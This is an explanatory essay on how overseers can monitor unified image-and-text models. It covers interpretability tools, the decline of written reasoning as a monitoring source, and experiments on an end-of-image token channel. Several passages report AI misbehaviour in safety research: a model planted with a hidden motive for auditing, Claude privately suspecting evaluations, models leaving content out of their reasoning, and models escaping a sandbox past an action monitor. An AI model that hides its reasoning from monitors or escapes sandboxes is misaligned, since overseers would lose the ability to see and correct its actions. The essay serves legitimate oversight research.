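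If people could read the vectors inside a network, they would have less need for readable messages between networks. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for translating these vectors into ordinary sentences. The method uses three copies of a language model. The first stays frozen and supplies an activation h, the vector at a chosen position and layer. The second turns h into a passage of text. The third tries to reconstruct h from the text alone, producing ĥ. Training rewards the second and third copies for bringing ĥ close to h. If the text omits something important, the third copy can't restore it and the reward falls.

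A high score does not guarantee a true explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) acknowledges that nothing in the training explicitly rewards text that people can understand or that describes the model faithfully. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, as a jointly trained planner and image generator could. However, the explanations became more informative as training went on in all three Claude models studied.

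Anthropic tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had given a hidden motive. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and an automated auditor had to find the single cause. With the autoencoder's explanations, and without seeing the training data behind the motive, the auditor succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time, but this was still better than the less than 3% it achieved with other tools for examining the model's internals.

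The method can also reveal things that no message between components would contain. In tests of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the explanations showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected a test, although it never wrote this down. The same signs appeared in fewer than 1% of the real conversations Anthropic examined. An overseer who read every word going in and out of the model would have missed the suspicion, and could miss the same kind of thing in a language model inside a pipeline.

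A second approach looks for single words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word, that show what a model is considering but has not written. Researchers find the patterns with the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each internal number changes slightly. The first version averaged these tables over many positions with equal weight, though some added mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a version that sorts activations into groups, fits a separate table to each and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It was better at recovering the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. However, the patterns are only a small part of the model's internal activity, and Claude is less able to report on the rest.

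Neither method has an established record on images. Anthropic trained its autoencoders on activations from text, so their explanations may be poor at positions that hold part of an image. The autoencoders are also slow, because they write hundreds of tokens about each activation. At 200 tokens per activation, explaining a single layer at all 4,096 positions of an Emu3 image would take more than 800,000 tokens. The explanations are also sometimes wrong, and one mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. People can catch that kind of error by checking the text, but they can't check a claim about the model's reasoning the same way. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for repeated themes and seek confirmation from other methods.

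*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team had aimed for a full account of how a network works, but this proved difficult, and the team now favors research that could improve safety within 18 months. Translating a network's activity into text has proved more tractable, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this. But the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar turn from full explanation to practical uses a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

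Agarwal is more pessimistic about multimodal models and argues that the usual tools do not yet transfer to them. One reason Agarwal gives is that these models often join very different encoders, which leaves researchers without a common unit to study. That objection applies more to LLaVA than to Emu3, whose single backbone handles every token the same way. Another reason is that networks entangle information from different modalities, so changing one can affect the rest unpredictably. This objection applies at least as much to unified models, and it is also a reason to doubt that reading a unified model's activity would let anyone disable one ability without affecting others.

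### When models write less of their reasoning down

The case that merging loses little oversight also depends on text that models write for themselves. Many current models reason in writing before they answer or act, and a monitor can read this reasoning. A unified model that writes out its plan before drawing could give overseers much of the information they would get from a pipeline's messages. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one advanced AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text.

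That text is becoming a less dependable source. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used AISI's pre-release tests to track the properties that make models possible to monitor, and found that many are weakening, some faster than expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed problems of about six minutes at most. Recent models are also better at leaving specific content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

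Monitors that look only at actions did worse too. AISI had models try to break out of a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, while a monitor watched what they did but not what they wrote. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behavior is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning.

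These tests involved agents working with text and code, but they bear on image generation. Deciding how to replace a cup with a bottle takes far less thought than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a capable unified model probably doesn't need to write a plan. If it does write one, the plan may omit some of what shapes the picture. Lindsey also worries that more of a model's thinking will happen without appearing in words, and gives this as a reason to develop tools that read activations directly. So as written reasoning declines, oversight depends more on tools that Anthropic does not yet trust as a main defense.

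Separating the components solves only part of the problem, because the planner in a pipeline can also reason without writing its reasons down, and a monitor may never learn why it chose a particular edit. But the planner still has to send the separate editor instructions in words that a monitor can read.

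## How image information reaches text inside a unified model

When a unified model answers a question about a photograph, information has to get from the image tokens to the words of the answer. If most of it passes through one identifiable place, the merged network still contains an interface that an overseer can monitor, but the information is much harder to monitor if it takes many routes at once.

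Serra and colleagues looked for such a place in six families of models. Two were native unified models: Chameleon, in versions with 7 and 34 billion parameters, and Emu3. The other four were built on language models that were already trained. LLaVA-OneVision (a successor to LLaVA-1.5) and Pixtral output only text, while Janus and VILA-U can also generate images. The public versions of Emu3 specialized in either generating or understanding images, so the researchers trained the generating version further until it could do both. In every model, an end-of-image token separates the image from the text that follows.

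### Images and text kept apart

The first test compared the vectors at image positions with those at text positions, using 10,000 captioned pictures, and found them further apart in Chameleon and Emu3, the more thoroughly merged models, than in LLaVA. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In Chameleon, the median similarity between image and text vectors stayed below 0.10 at every layer. In Emu3 it began at about 0.2 and fell to zero, while in LLaVA it rose from 0.2 to 0.5. When the vectors were grouped into clusters, every cluster in Chameleon and Emu3 held only image vectors or only text vectors, whereas LLaVA's later layers mixed the two.

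Chameleon and Emu3 can nevertheless answer questions about pictures, so something must carry information across the gap. Serra and colleagues reasoned that the text should attend heavily to a token that carries this information, and that the token's vector should hold information about what the picture shows. They checked for both properties using 10,000 photographs of animals from 100 classes, each followed by the unfinished sentence "This animal is a".

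An image position j's share of the text's attention is the sum of the weights A(i, j) from all text positions i, averaged over the layer's attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism) and scaled so that the shares of all positions add up to 1. In Chameleon-7B, the end-of-image token received 40% to 50% of the text's attention to the image between layers 2 and 6. In Emu3, it received more than 30% to 40% after layer 10. In LLaVA, its share was 10% to 20% in the early layers and lower after that.

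To measure content, they used neighborhood overlap:

χ = (1 / nk) · Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ G(i)|

Here n is the number of images. N(i) is the set of k images whose vectors, at a given layer and token position, are closest to image i's vector. G(i) is the set of images that should be close to image i, here all images of the same kind of animal. If k is 30, a flamingo image with 12 other flamingos among its nearest neighbors contributes 12/30, or 0.4. Vectors with no information about the animal would score about 0.01, because the images are divided equally among 100 kinds of animal.

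The end-of-image token scored above 0.4 in Chameleon-7B and above 0.25 in Emu3. In both models, ordinary image tokens held some information about the animal in early layers but lost it after about layer 10. The pattern was reversed in LLaVA, where ordinary image tokens scored above 0.4 and the end-of-image token scored below 0.1 in later layers.

Finding out whether a model depends on a token requires interfering with it, because neither the attention the token receives nor the information it holds is enough evidence by itself. In Chameleon's middle and final layers, the last image token before the end-of-image token received 66% to 86% of the text's attention, but its overlap score was close to zero. In Janus, the end-of-image token held plenty of information about the animal, but later tests showed that the model didn't depend on it.

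### Blocking and replacing one token

Serra and colleagues ran two attention knockouts on 2,000 examples from each benchmark. One stopped the text from attending to the end-of-image token. The other stopped the text from attending to any of the image tokens before it, but left the end-of-image token accessible. The table gives scores on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, and on captioning MS-COCO photographs, where a standard formula measures how similar the captions are to ones people wrote.

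| Model | Questions, intact | End token blocked | Image tokens blocked | Captions, intact | End token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Pixtral | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Janus | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
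| VILA-U | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

Blocking the end-of-image token ruined Chameleon-7B's captions, even though text tokens could still attend to every image token. The larger Chameleon's caption score also fell, from 0.47 to 0.01. For animal classes, blocking the end-of-image token reduced neighborhood overlap at Chameleon-7B's output from 0.46 to 0.01, which is no better than chance, while blocking all the image tokens left it at 0.47. Blocking the end-of-image token hardly affected the other four model families, but blocking the image tokens ruined their captions.

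*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 study of Qwen3-VL, points out that a knockout measures how much worse a model does without a route, not whether the model uses that route in normal operation. Chameleon, for example, might fail simply because it has never had to write a caption without seeing where the image ends. Activation patching avoids this problem by replacing a vector with one the model produced on a different input.

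Serra and colleagues chose ten pairs of animals, such as a bald eagle and a barn spider, with 100 photographs of each animal. They ran the model on a photograph of the second animal and saved the vector at the end-of-image token. Then they ran it on a photograph of the first animal and, at one chosen layer, replaced the vector at that token with the saved one, leaving the photograph's own tokens unchanged. They measured how far the output had moved with the score Σ min(q, p), where q is the probability the patched model gave to each possible next word and p is the probability the model gave that word for the second photograph. The score is 1 if the probabilities are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

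The score peaked at 0.86 in Chameleon and 0.70 in Emu3. The second animal became more probable than the one in the photograph in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3. So swapping a single vector was usually enough to make Chameleon name the second animal, even though it still had access to more than a thousand tokens depicting the first. The same swap had no measurable effect on LLaVA.

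Chameleon is evidence against the claim that merging components removes the interfaces between them. Although it is a single network, it developed an internal boundary during training, at a single token, that no engineer had designed. LLaVA, which engineers assembled from separate parts, has no equivalent token. An overseer can still block a picture at LLaVA's connector, but to change how the model interprets the picture, they would have to alter hundreds of vectors instead of one. The number of components a model was built from is therefore a poor guide to where overseers can intervene.

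### What a model can answer without the picture

The question-answering scores are harder to interpret than the captions, because a model can often guess an answer without using the picture, such as "yellow" for the color of a banana. Serra and colleagues don't report scores without a picture, which would show how much of each result comes from guessing. The nearest substitute is the knockout that blocks all the image tokens. With that knockout, Pixtral scored 0.37 and VILA-U 0.39 on questions, although their captions showed that almost nothing from the picture was reaching the text. These two models would probably score somewhat less than 0.4 by guessing alone.

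Suppose the same is true of Emu3, and it could score 0.38 by guessing. The picture would then add only 0.19 to reach the intact score of 0.57. Blocking the end-of-image token lowers the score to 0.48, which would remove about half of that gain. The raw drop of 0.09 would therefore understate the token's importance.

Other scores are too low for guessing to explain. LLaVA and Janus got 0.00 with the image tokens blocked, so the knockout must have disrupted their ability to answer as well as hiding the picture. The same may have happened to Chameleon-7B, which scored 0.25 with the end-of-image token blocked, less than Pixtral and VILA-U score with almost no visual information. Chameleon is a weaker model and may just be worse at guessing. Either way, its fall from 0.51 to 0.25 doesn't show how much visual information the token carries, and the patching results are better evidence of that.

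### Why the token is not yet a monitor

An overseer who wanted to use the end-of-image token as a checkpoint would first have to account for image information that bypasses it. Emu3's captions kept about half their score when the token was blocked, so much of the picture reached the text another way. Emu3 also performed worse on questions when it couldn't read the image tokens than when it couldn't read the end-of-image token. One possible reason is that the end-of-image token summarizes the main subject, while the details that particular questions ask about travel directly from the image tokens. If so, a monitor that checked only the end-of-image token could miss harmful content in a detail, such as a line of small print.

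Chameleon has a second route. Serra and colleagues conclude that the end-of-image token is the only special token that plays a significant role, but blocking the last token of the image itself cut Chameleon-7B's caption score from 0.48 to 0.32. Blocking the same token in the 34-billion-parameter version made almost no difference.

The experiments also covered only information moving from image to text. When a unified model edits a photograph, the tokens of the new picture can attend directly to those of the old one. If a user asks it to replace a woman's coffee cup with a bottle of wine, information about her face and the kitchen behind her could pass from one picture to the other without going through the end-of-image token or any text. The user's request also has to travel from text to image, which the experiments did not test.

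Even where the channel is strong, an overseer can't read it the way a person reads a tool call. The overlap scores show that pictures of the same animal produce similar vectors. To use this similarity for monitoring, someone would have to train a classifier for each kind of content they wanted to detect, then show that it works on messier pictures than ImageNet's animal photos.

Training can also spread image information beyond the end-of-image token. Serra and colleagues trained Chameleon-7B and Emu3 on 15,000 further examples while preventing the text from reading that token. After one pass through the data, the models did almost as well with the token blocked as without the block, and their normal performance had hardly changed. Ordinary training on the same examples left the channel in place. The aim was to make the models more robust, since an attacker who can manipulate one token could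 change how the model interprets a whole image. But a developer could also remove this interface with little training, and the change would not show up in benchmark scores. Anyone relying on the token would have to test it again after each round of training.

It is also unclear which models have such a channel. Serra and colleagues suggest that three conditions together produce it: the model generates both images and text, its developers trained it from scratch on both, and its image tokens encode local visual detail rather than meaning. Janus and VILA-U generate images but lack the channel, so generating images isn't enough. But Chameleon and Emu3 meet all three conditions, and no model in the study meets only the last two, so the experiments can't separate the effects of the three conditions. The models are also small by current standards, with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters.

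### Newer models

No one seems to have repeated the knockout and patching tests on a native unified model newer than Emu3. The closest evidence comes from studies that had other aims.

*PACE* (2026) describes a method that reduces computation by discarding image tokens partway through the network. It uses "native" for any model that reads pixels without a separate encoder, including models built on a finished language model. With a quarter of the image tokens left, one such model, SAIL-7B, lost 2.6% of its score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, and 11.2% on MathVista, which tests mathematics with pictures. Qwen3-VL, which has a separate encoder, lost 11.9% and 43.7% on the same tests. Encoder-free models evidently don't need most image tokens in their later layers, which would be expected if a few positions had already collected the content of the rest. But the method keeps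 the tokens that matter most to the text, so the content may still be spread across those. The researchers did not test the end-of-image token separately.

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where a New Concept Must Enter*, studied both directions, although they followed newly learned concepts rather than the content of a single picture. They made up 56 objects, each a three-dimensional model with an invented name. In one condition they taught BAGEL to draw each object from its name, and in the other they taught it to name each object from pictures. They then tested the skill they hadn't taught.

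Training BAGEL only to name the objects helped it draw them, and training it only to draw them helped it recognize their names. After the naming training, an image-matching program matched BAGEL's drawings to the right object out of 24 in 36% of cases, compared with 4% before training and 65% after direct training in drawing. After the drawing training, BAGEL chose the right name from four options 52% of the time, about twice chance. But in a test on some of the objects, it did no better than the untrained model when it had to produce the name without options. *Modal Aphasia* reports a similar gap for images that models have memorized.

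This knowledge reached image generation through parameters that both tasks use, not through an attention channel. Qiu and colleagues tested this by restricting which parameters in BAGEL's shared pathway could change while it learned the objects' names. When only the attention parameters could change, BAGEL learned the names but could hardly draw the objects. It could draw them about as well as with unrestricted training when only the feed-forward parameters, which transform the vector at each position separately, could change. Blocking attention to a token therefore wouldn't remove this knowledge.

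The layer at which a concept enters the network also matters. With all of BAGEL's parameters frozen, an edit to its internal vectors at layer 7 of 28 let it draw a new object, while the same edit at layer 14 or later had no effect. Qiu and colleagues compared four models and found this early window only in those that understand images through an encoder trained to capture meaning, not in those that use a codebook for reconstructing pictures. Chameleon and Emu3, the models with the narrow channel, use such codebooks. This suggests a trade-off, though four models are too few to establish it. A network in which images and text share a format can pass concepts between drawing and describing more easily, but may have no single place where an overseer can intercept them.

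### Shared parameters, different processing

The separation in Chameleon and Emu3 raises the question of how much two tasks share just because they run through the same parameters. *AIA* (2025) examined this by comparing models with different degrees of built-in separation, from the fully shared Emu3, through Janus-Pro with its two image pathways, to BAGEL with its duplicated backbone. For each layer, the researchers measured how much attention crosses between image and text. When a model was drawing, for example, they added up each image token's attention to the words of the prompt, then averaged over image tokens and attention heads. They did this for 100 examples per model, both for drawing and for answering questions about images.

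In every model, layers with a lot of attention between image and text during drawing tended to have little of it during understanding. This pattern varied very little with the prompt. It persisted in models with more separation between the tasks, although each task then looked more like the same task in a specialized model. *AIA* concludes that separating the parameters works by letting each task behave like its specialized counterpart, without resolving the conflict between them.

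The researchers then tried to get the same benefit without separating anything. They added a training penalty that grew as a model's attention pattern moved away from that of a good specialized model. Emu3's score on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, rose from 31.6 to 35.7, and its score for generating images that match a prompt rose from 0.60 to 0.67. Janus-Pro improved less, from 40.7 to 42.1 and from 0.80 to 0.81. This is relevant to oversight because developers can adjust how information moves between modalities by adding a term in training. A similar term might keep that information in a channel that people can monitor, but the researchers used this one only to improve performance.

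These measurements show where attention goes but not what information it carries, and Chameleon's last image token shows that the two can differ. Still, other evidence points to a similar division. *Uni-X* (2025) found that when a fully shared network is trained on images and text, the two push its parameters in conflicting directions most strongly in the first and last layers. How much a model changes when it is made unified also depends on how this is done. *TorchUMM* (2026) compared how the internal vectors of unified models and the models they started from responded to small prompt changes that preserved meaning. OmniGen2, which uses a separate module to generate images, behaved much like the model it started from, while the more thoroughly merged Show-o2 did not. Findings about a language model's internals may therefore apply to some unified models built from it but not to others.

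### "Pseudo-unification"

Yang, Kong and Rao (2026), in *Pseudo-Unification*, argue that most unified models share parameters but not a way of processing. Their example is a puzzle whose answer is the American flag. BAGEL answers correctly in text but fails to draw the flag, while Harmon, a much smaller model, does both.

To look for a cause inside the networks, the researchers measured how varied a model's vectors are. They computed the similarity of every pair of vectors in a sequence z as exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. They then applied an entropy formula to the table of similarities. The resulting score is zero if all the vectors are identical and rises as they form more distinct groups. To estimate how loosely a reply depends on its prompt, the researchers subtracted the entropy of the prompt's vectors from that of the prompt and reply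 together. In a test with artificial data, the result was near zero when the reply copied the prompt and highest when the two were unrelated.

Yang and colleagues applied the method to ten models, counting different sizes and versions separately. Entropy changed differently across the layers for images and text. In BAGEL, the entropy of a text prompt fell sharply in the early layers and recovered only to between 5 and 6, while that of an image prompt began at about 9 and stayed there. In almost every model they compared, text replies also depended less closely on their prompts than generated images did. The exception was Harmon, whose two scores reached a similar level in the final layers. Yang and colleagues attribute this to Harmon's training, in which it learns to fill in hidden parts of an image from the visible parts, much as a language model predicts a missing word from context.

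The difference between images and text within a model is plausible, but the explanation for it is less well supported. The supplement to *Pseudo-Unification* lists overall scores for Harmon of 9.78 for text and 7.58 for images. That gap of 2.20 is larger than Show-o2's 0.21, so Harmon isn't the most consistent model on these figures. Across all ten models, the score for image generation correlated only weakly (0.405) with RealUnify, a benchmark of how well understanding and generation support each other. The correlation rose to 0.786 when the researchers kept only the seven models with a similar design. A theorem in the supplement also implies that the measure should be small when prompt and reply are barely related, but the test with artificial data found the opposite.

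If a unified model's text and pictures can disagree about the answer to the same puzzle, as in the flag example, an overseer can't rely on asking the model in words what it is about to draw, whatever the cause of the disagreement.

### Visual processing with no picture present

A monitor at the end-of-image token would also miss any influence that visual training has on how the model processes text without images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, tested for this influence in models including Chameleon, Emu3, BAGEL and Janus-Pro. They subtracted a model's average image vector from its average text vector and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction v. Then they gave the model text-only problems and removed the component along v from each internal vector h at chosen layers, replacing h with h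 − (h·v)v.

Intervening on one direction in Chameleon-7B lowered its accuracy at following written directions around a grid by 27.6 percentage points. Its accuracy on true-or-false logic rose by 5.6 points, so the intervention hadn't simply damaged the model. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. A similar intervention on LLaMA-7B, a comparable language model without visual training, lowered accuracy on the grid problems by only 2 points. Emu3, BAGEL and Janus-Pro showed a weaker contrast between spatial and logical problems. In the larger Chameleon, the direction had this effect only when it was calculated differently.

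Zhang and colleagues show that solving some text problems depends on internal structure that visual training created or strengthened, though they do not claim that the models form mental pictures. The input contains no image, so there is no end-of-image token to monitor. In BAGEL and Janus-Pro, the direction with the selective effect came from the vectors used for drawing, while the one from image understanding caused broader damage. Deleting BAGEL's drawing parameters would therefore not undo any changes that learning to draw may have made to the parameters that process text.

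## What a dissociation can show about separate parts

Zhang and colleagues removed a single direction from Chameleon's internal vectors, which made the model much worse at spatial problems and slightly better at logical ones. This may not mean that Chameleon has a separate part for spatial reasoning. Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain damage, have argued for decades about when a selective loss is good evidence of a separate part. Their arguments apply to unified models because researchers test these models in much the same way, by disabling something and seeing which abilities suffer.

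### Brain damage and selective loss

Aphasia is an impairment of language that follows brain damage, often from a stroke. Asked to name a picture of a cat, one person with aphasia might say "dog" and another "mat". Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, describe the leading theory, in which people first choose a word for its meaning and then assemble its sounds. "Dog" suggests a failure in choosing the word, and "mat" a failure in assembling its sounds. But researchers used these same errors to define the two stages, so the errors are weak evidence that the stages are separate, as Yang and colleagues point out.

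Beauvois's *Optic Aphasia* (1982) examines a narrower problem. People with optic aphasia cannot name objects they see, but they can recognize them by sight and can name them when they encounter them another way, such as by touch. Their vision and speech both seem to work, so the fault appears to lie in the connection between the two.

Neuropsychologists call this a single dissociation, because damage has impaired one ability (naming by sight) and spared another (naming by touch). A double dissociation needs a second patient with the reverse pattern. Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term in 1955 and required the two patients to have damage in different places (Davies, 2010, *Double Dissociation*). Later researchers more interested in the mind than the brain dropped that requirement.

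After surgery on both sides of his brain, a patient known as HM could repeat six digits but could not form new long-term memories. This fitted the theory of the time, in which information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. Researchers then described KF, who after a head injury could recall only the first of two digits, yet learned new material normally. The psychologist Tim Shallice called such a patient "theoretically impossible" when he first heard about KF. Together, the cases favored a different theory, with a route into long-term memory that bypasses the short-term store for spoken words.

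### Why one patient is not enough

Suppose two patients take the same naming tests as a healthy person and get these invented scores out of 100.

| | Naming by sight | Naming by touch |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | 95 | 95 |
| Patient A | 40 | 90 |
| Patient B | 90 | 35 |

Patient A's scores alone don't show that the two tasks use different parts of the mind. A single naming system could handle both, with naming by sight needing 80% of its capacity and naming by touch only 50%. Damage that left 60% of the capacity would then impair only naming by sight. In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) compare this to a damaged knee that lets someone walk but not run, even though both use the knee.

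Patient B rules this explanation out. If both tasks depend on one system, and having more of it never makes performance worse, then the patient who does better on either task must have more of the system left. Patient A is better at naming by touch and Patient B is better at naming by sight, so each would need to have more left than the other, which is impossible.

The argument works only if each patient beats the other on one task. In 1988, Shallice showed that it isn't enough for the patients to have different best tasks. Suppose Patient C scores 60 by sight and 80 by touch, while Patient D scores 40 by sight and 20 by touch. C does better by touch than by sight, and D does the reverse, but C beats D on both tests. A single system could produce these scores if mild damage barely affects naming by touch but severe damage sharply reduces it, while naming by sight declines steadily as damage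 increases.

### What the inference assumes

Even a crossover is evidence for separate components only under certain assumptions, several of which Alfonso Caramazza set out in 1986. One is that damage can weaken or delete components of the mind but cannot add new ones, and that the undamaged components keep working as before. Another is that all healthy people have the same arrangement of components, so researchers can combine evidence from different patients. Davies adds that the components must be at least partly in different places in the brain, because otherwise almost any injury would damage all of them.

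Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, criticized what she called the locality assumption, that damage to one part of the brain leaves the other parts working as before. If the parts constantly exchange information, damage to one changes what the others receive. Suppose people recognize blurry objects partly through feedback from their general knowledge. Damage to that knowledge could then make their vision seem impaired, even though the visual parts of the brain were intact.

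*Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994) replied that many neuropsychologists already shared Farah's doubts about the locality assumption, and that giving it up doesn't commit anyone to the view that knowledge is spread across a whole network. Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, questioned how Farah's computer models violated the assumption. Farah's worry is still hard to dismiss for transformers, because each layer adds to vectors that every later layer uses. Damage to an early layer therefore changes the input to all the layers after it.

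### Double dissociations without separate parts

Shallice himself gave a simple counterexample to the inference. Two people with blind spots in different parts of their visual field show a double dissociation, because each can see where the other cannot. But the brain areas that process those two regions are parts of one continuous map, so it makes little sense to call them separate systems.

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, used a neural network that he and Shallice had built to imitate reading disorders. The network reproduced a double dissociation between abstract and concrete words without any part devoted to either kind. The same pattern had been seen in two patients. One could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while the other could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Plaut's result means that this pattern doesn't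 by itself show that the brain handles the two kinds of word separately.

The network learned 40 words. It converted a word's letters into a set of features representing its meaning, and then converted the meaning into sounds. A direct pathway from the letters produced a rough version of the meaning, and a loop of "clean-up" units refined it. When Plaut removed 20% of the connections from the letters to the next layer, the network lost mostly abstract words. When he removed 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, it lost mostly concrete ones.

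Every word used both the direct pathway and the loop, but to different degrees. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so during training the loop became better at restoring them. It could correct a poor first attempt at a concrete word, but damage to the loop made errors on these words more likely. Abstract words got less help from the loop and depended more on an accurate first attempt. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, accepts this account and argues that the remaining disagreement is over whether to call the two damaged places "modules". For oversight, the name matters less than the fact that neither place handled only one kind of word.

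Malharin and colleagues looked for the same effect in a simpler network, with one set of connections from letters to meaning and another among the meaning units. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and removed random connections from all 100 copies. Damage to the connections from letters to meaning left some copies worse at abstract words and others worse at concrete words. Damage among the meaning units almost always hurt concrete words more. However, the researchers counted a double dissociation whenever some copies did worse on one kind of word and others did worse on the other. They did not require the scores to cross over, so this result is weaker than a reader might expect from Plaut's title.

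Chance can also produce a double dissociation. Davies describes an experiment by Plunkett and Bandelow on a network that formed plurals and past tenses through a single route. They damaged it 13,720 times, removing a random 1% of its connections each time. In 126 cases, the network kept at least 95% of its original performance on regular verbs but fell to half or less on irregular ones. In one case, it did the reverse. The chance that two damaged networks picked at random would form this double dissociation was about 1.3 in a million. But researchers don't pick patients at random, and the most striking cases are the ones that become well known. Juola and Plunkett had already argued, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, that such pairs just come from the two tails of a bell curve.

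Bullinaria replies that many of these effects come from using small networks, in which one connection can matter so much that it acts like a module. He and Nick Chater found that in larger networks, apparent double dissociations turned into single ones, with regular patterns surviving damage better than irregular ones. Today's models are much larger, so such artifacts should be less of a problem.

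Size doesn't remove every problem, though. Bullinaria produced a crossover in a network whose knowledge was spread widely, by showing it irregular items about 30 times as often as regular ones. Frequent training protected the irregular items, and consistency protected the regular ones. Which group survived better depended on how much damage he did and whether he removed units or connections. Developers may train a unified model on far more text than images, or the reverse, so a difference in how well two abilities survive damage could reflect the amount of training rather than separate parts.

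### What the scores can prove

The argument from Patients A and B assumed that having more of the shared system never makes either task worse. John Dunn and Kim Kirsner showed in 1988 that the inference fails without some such assumption, because a single process could cause both deficits if increasing it helped one task and harmed the other. They returned to the question in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003).

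Davies reports that Christopher Kello and colleagues built a network with this property. They trained it normally, then changed a single number that multiplied the signals reaching its hidden units. This produced both halves of a double dissociation, since the network did better on unfamiliar items than on exceptions to the rules when the number was low, and better on the exceptions when it was high.

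Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stronger test, called a reversed association. According to Kadlec and van Rooij, this pattern is enough to infer at least two processes. Suppose Patient E scores 30 on both naming tests. Both scores rise from E to A, but from A to B one rises while the other falls. A single setting could not produce both changes if each score always rose or always fell as the setting increased. But two processes need not be two separable parts. Plaut's direct pathway and clean-up loop were different processes, yet reading any word required both.

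### Lesions in a microprocessor

In the experiments on reading networks, researchers knew the wiring but had to work out what each part did. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a chip that engineers understand completely, the one used in the Apple I and Commodore 64. In a simulation that modeled each of its 3,510 transistors, they removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

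Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The other 385 stopped some games but not others, and some of these stopped only one. A researcher could pair a "Donkey Kong transistor" with a "Space Invaders transistor" and report a double dissociation, even though no transistor is specialized for a game. Each helps with a simple operation, such as adding two numbers, that one game happened to need in a way the others did not.

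Jonas and Kording caution against generalizing from processors to brains. They also note that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating one simple operation, and that removing larger pieces, such as the whole graphics chip, might reveal a rough division of labor. The problem is therefore partly the choice of tasks, since playing a video game uses many operations at once, as does drawing a picture from a written request. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* similarly argues, based on damage to a simple electrical system, that double dissociations typically won't reveal a system's real modules even when it has them.

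### Evidence rather than proof

Davies argues that a double dissociation is useful evidence if it makes it more likely that there are separate components. He doesn't think neuropsychologists need to prove this from the data, because scientists rarely prove theories that way.

Bayes' theorem describes how much more likely. Let T₂ be the theory that two tasks use separate components, T₁ the theory that they share one, and DD the observation of a double dissociation. Then:

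P(T₂ | DD) / P(T₁ | DD) = [P(DD | T₂) / P(DD | T₁)] × [P(T₂) / P(T₁)]

The last term gives the odds before the observation, and the term before it gives the strength of the evidence. Davies illustrates this with an imaginary brain that has two locations. He supposes that a single shared system would produce a double dissociation in 0.1% of pairs of patients. Separate components have an even chance of occupying different locations, and if they do, damage in different places produces the pattern 10% of the time. Averaged over the possibilities, the probability of a double dissociation under T₂ is 2.55%, so the evidence is 25.5 times as likely if the components are separate. If researchers also know that the two patients have damage in different places, as Teuber required, the factor rises to 50.5.

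Those numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the starting odds matter. If a single system had seemed 100 times as likely as separate ones, it would still be about four times as likely after evidence that favored separate systems by a factor of 25.5. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) offer a related defense, arguing from models of spelling that damage can still be informative about networks whose parts have blurred boundaries. Researchers would then learn how the network divides the work, which may not correspond to a list of parts.

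### When the patient is a neural network

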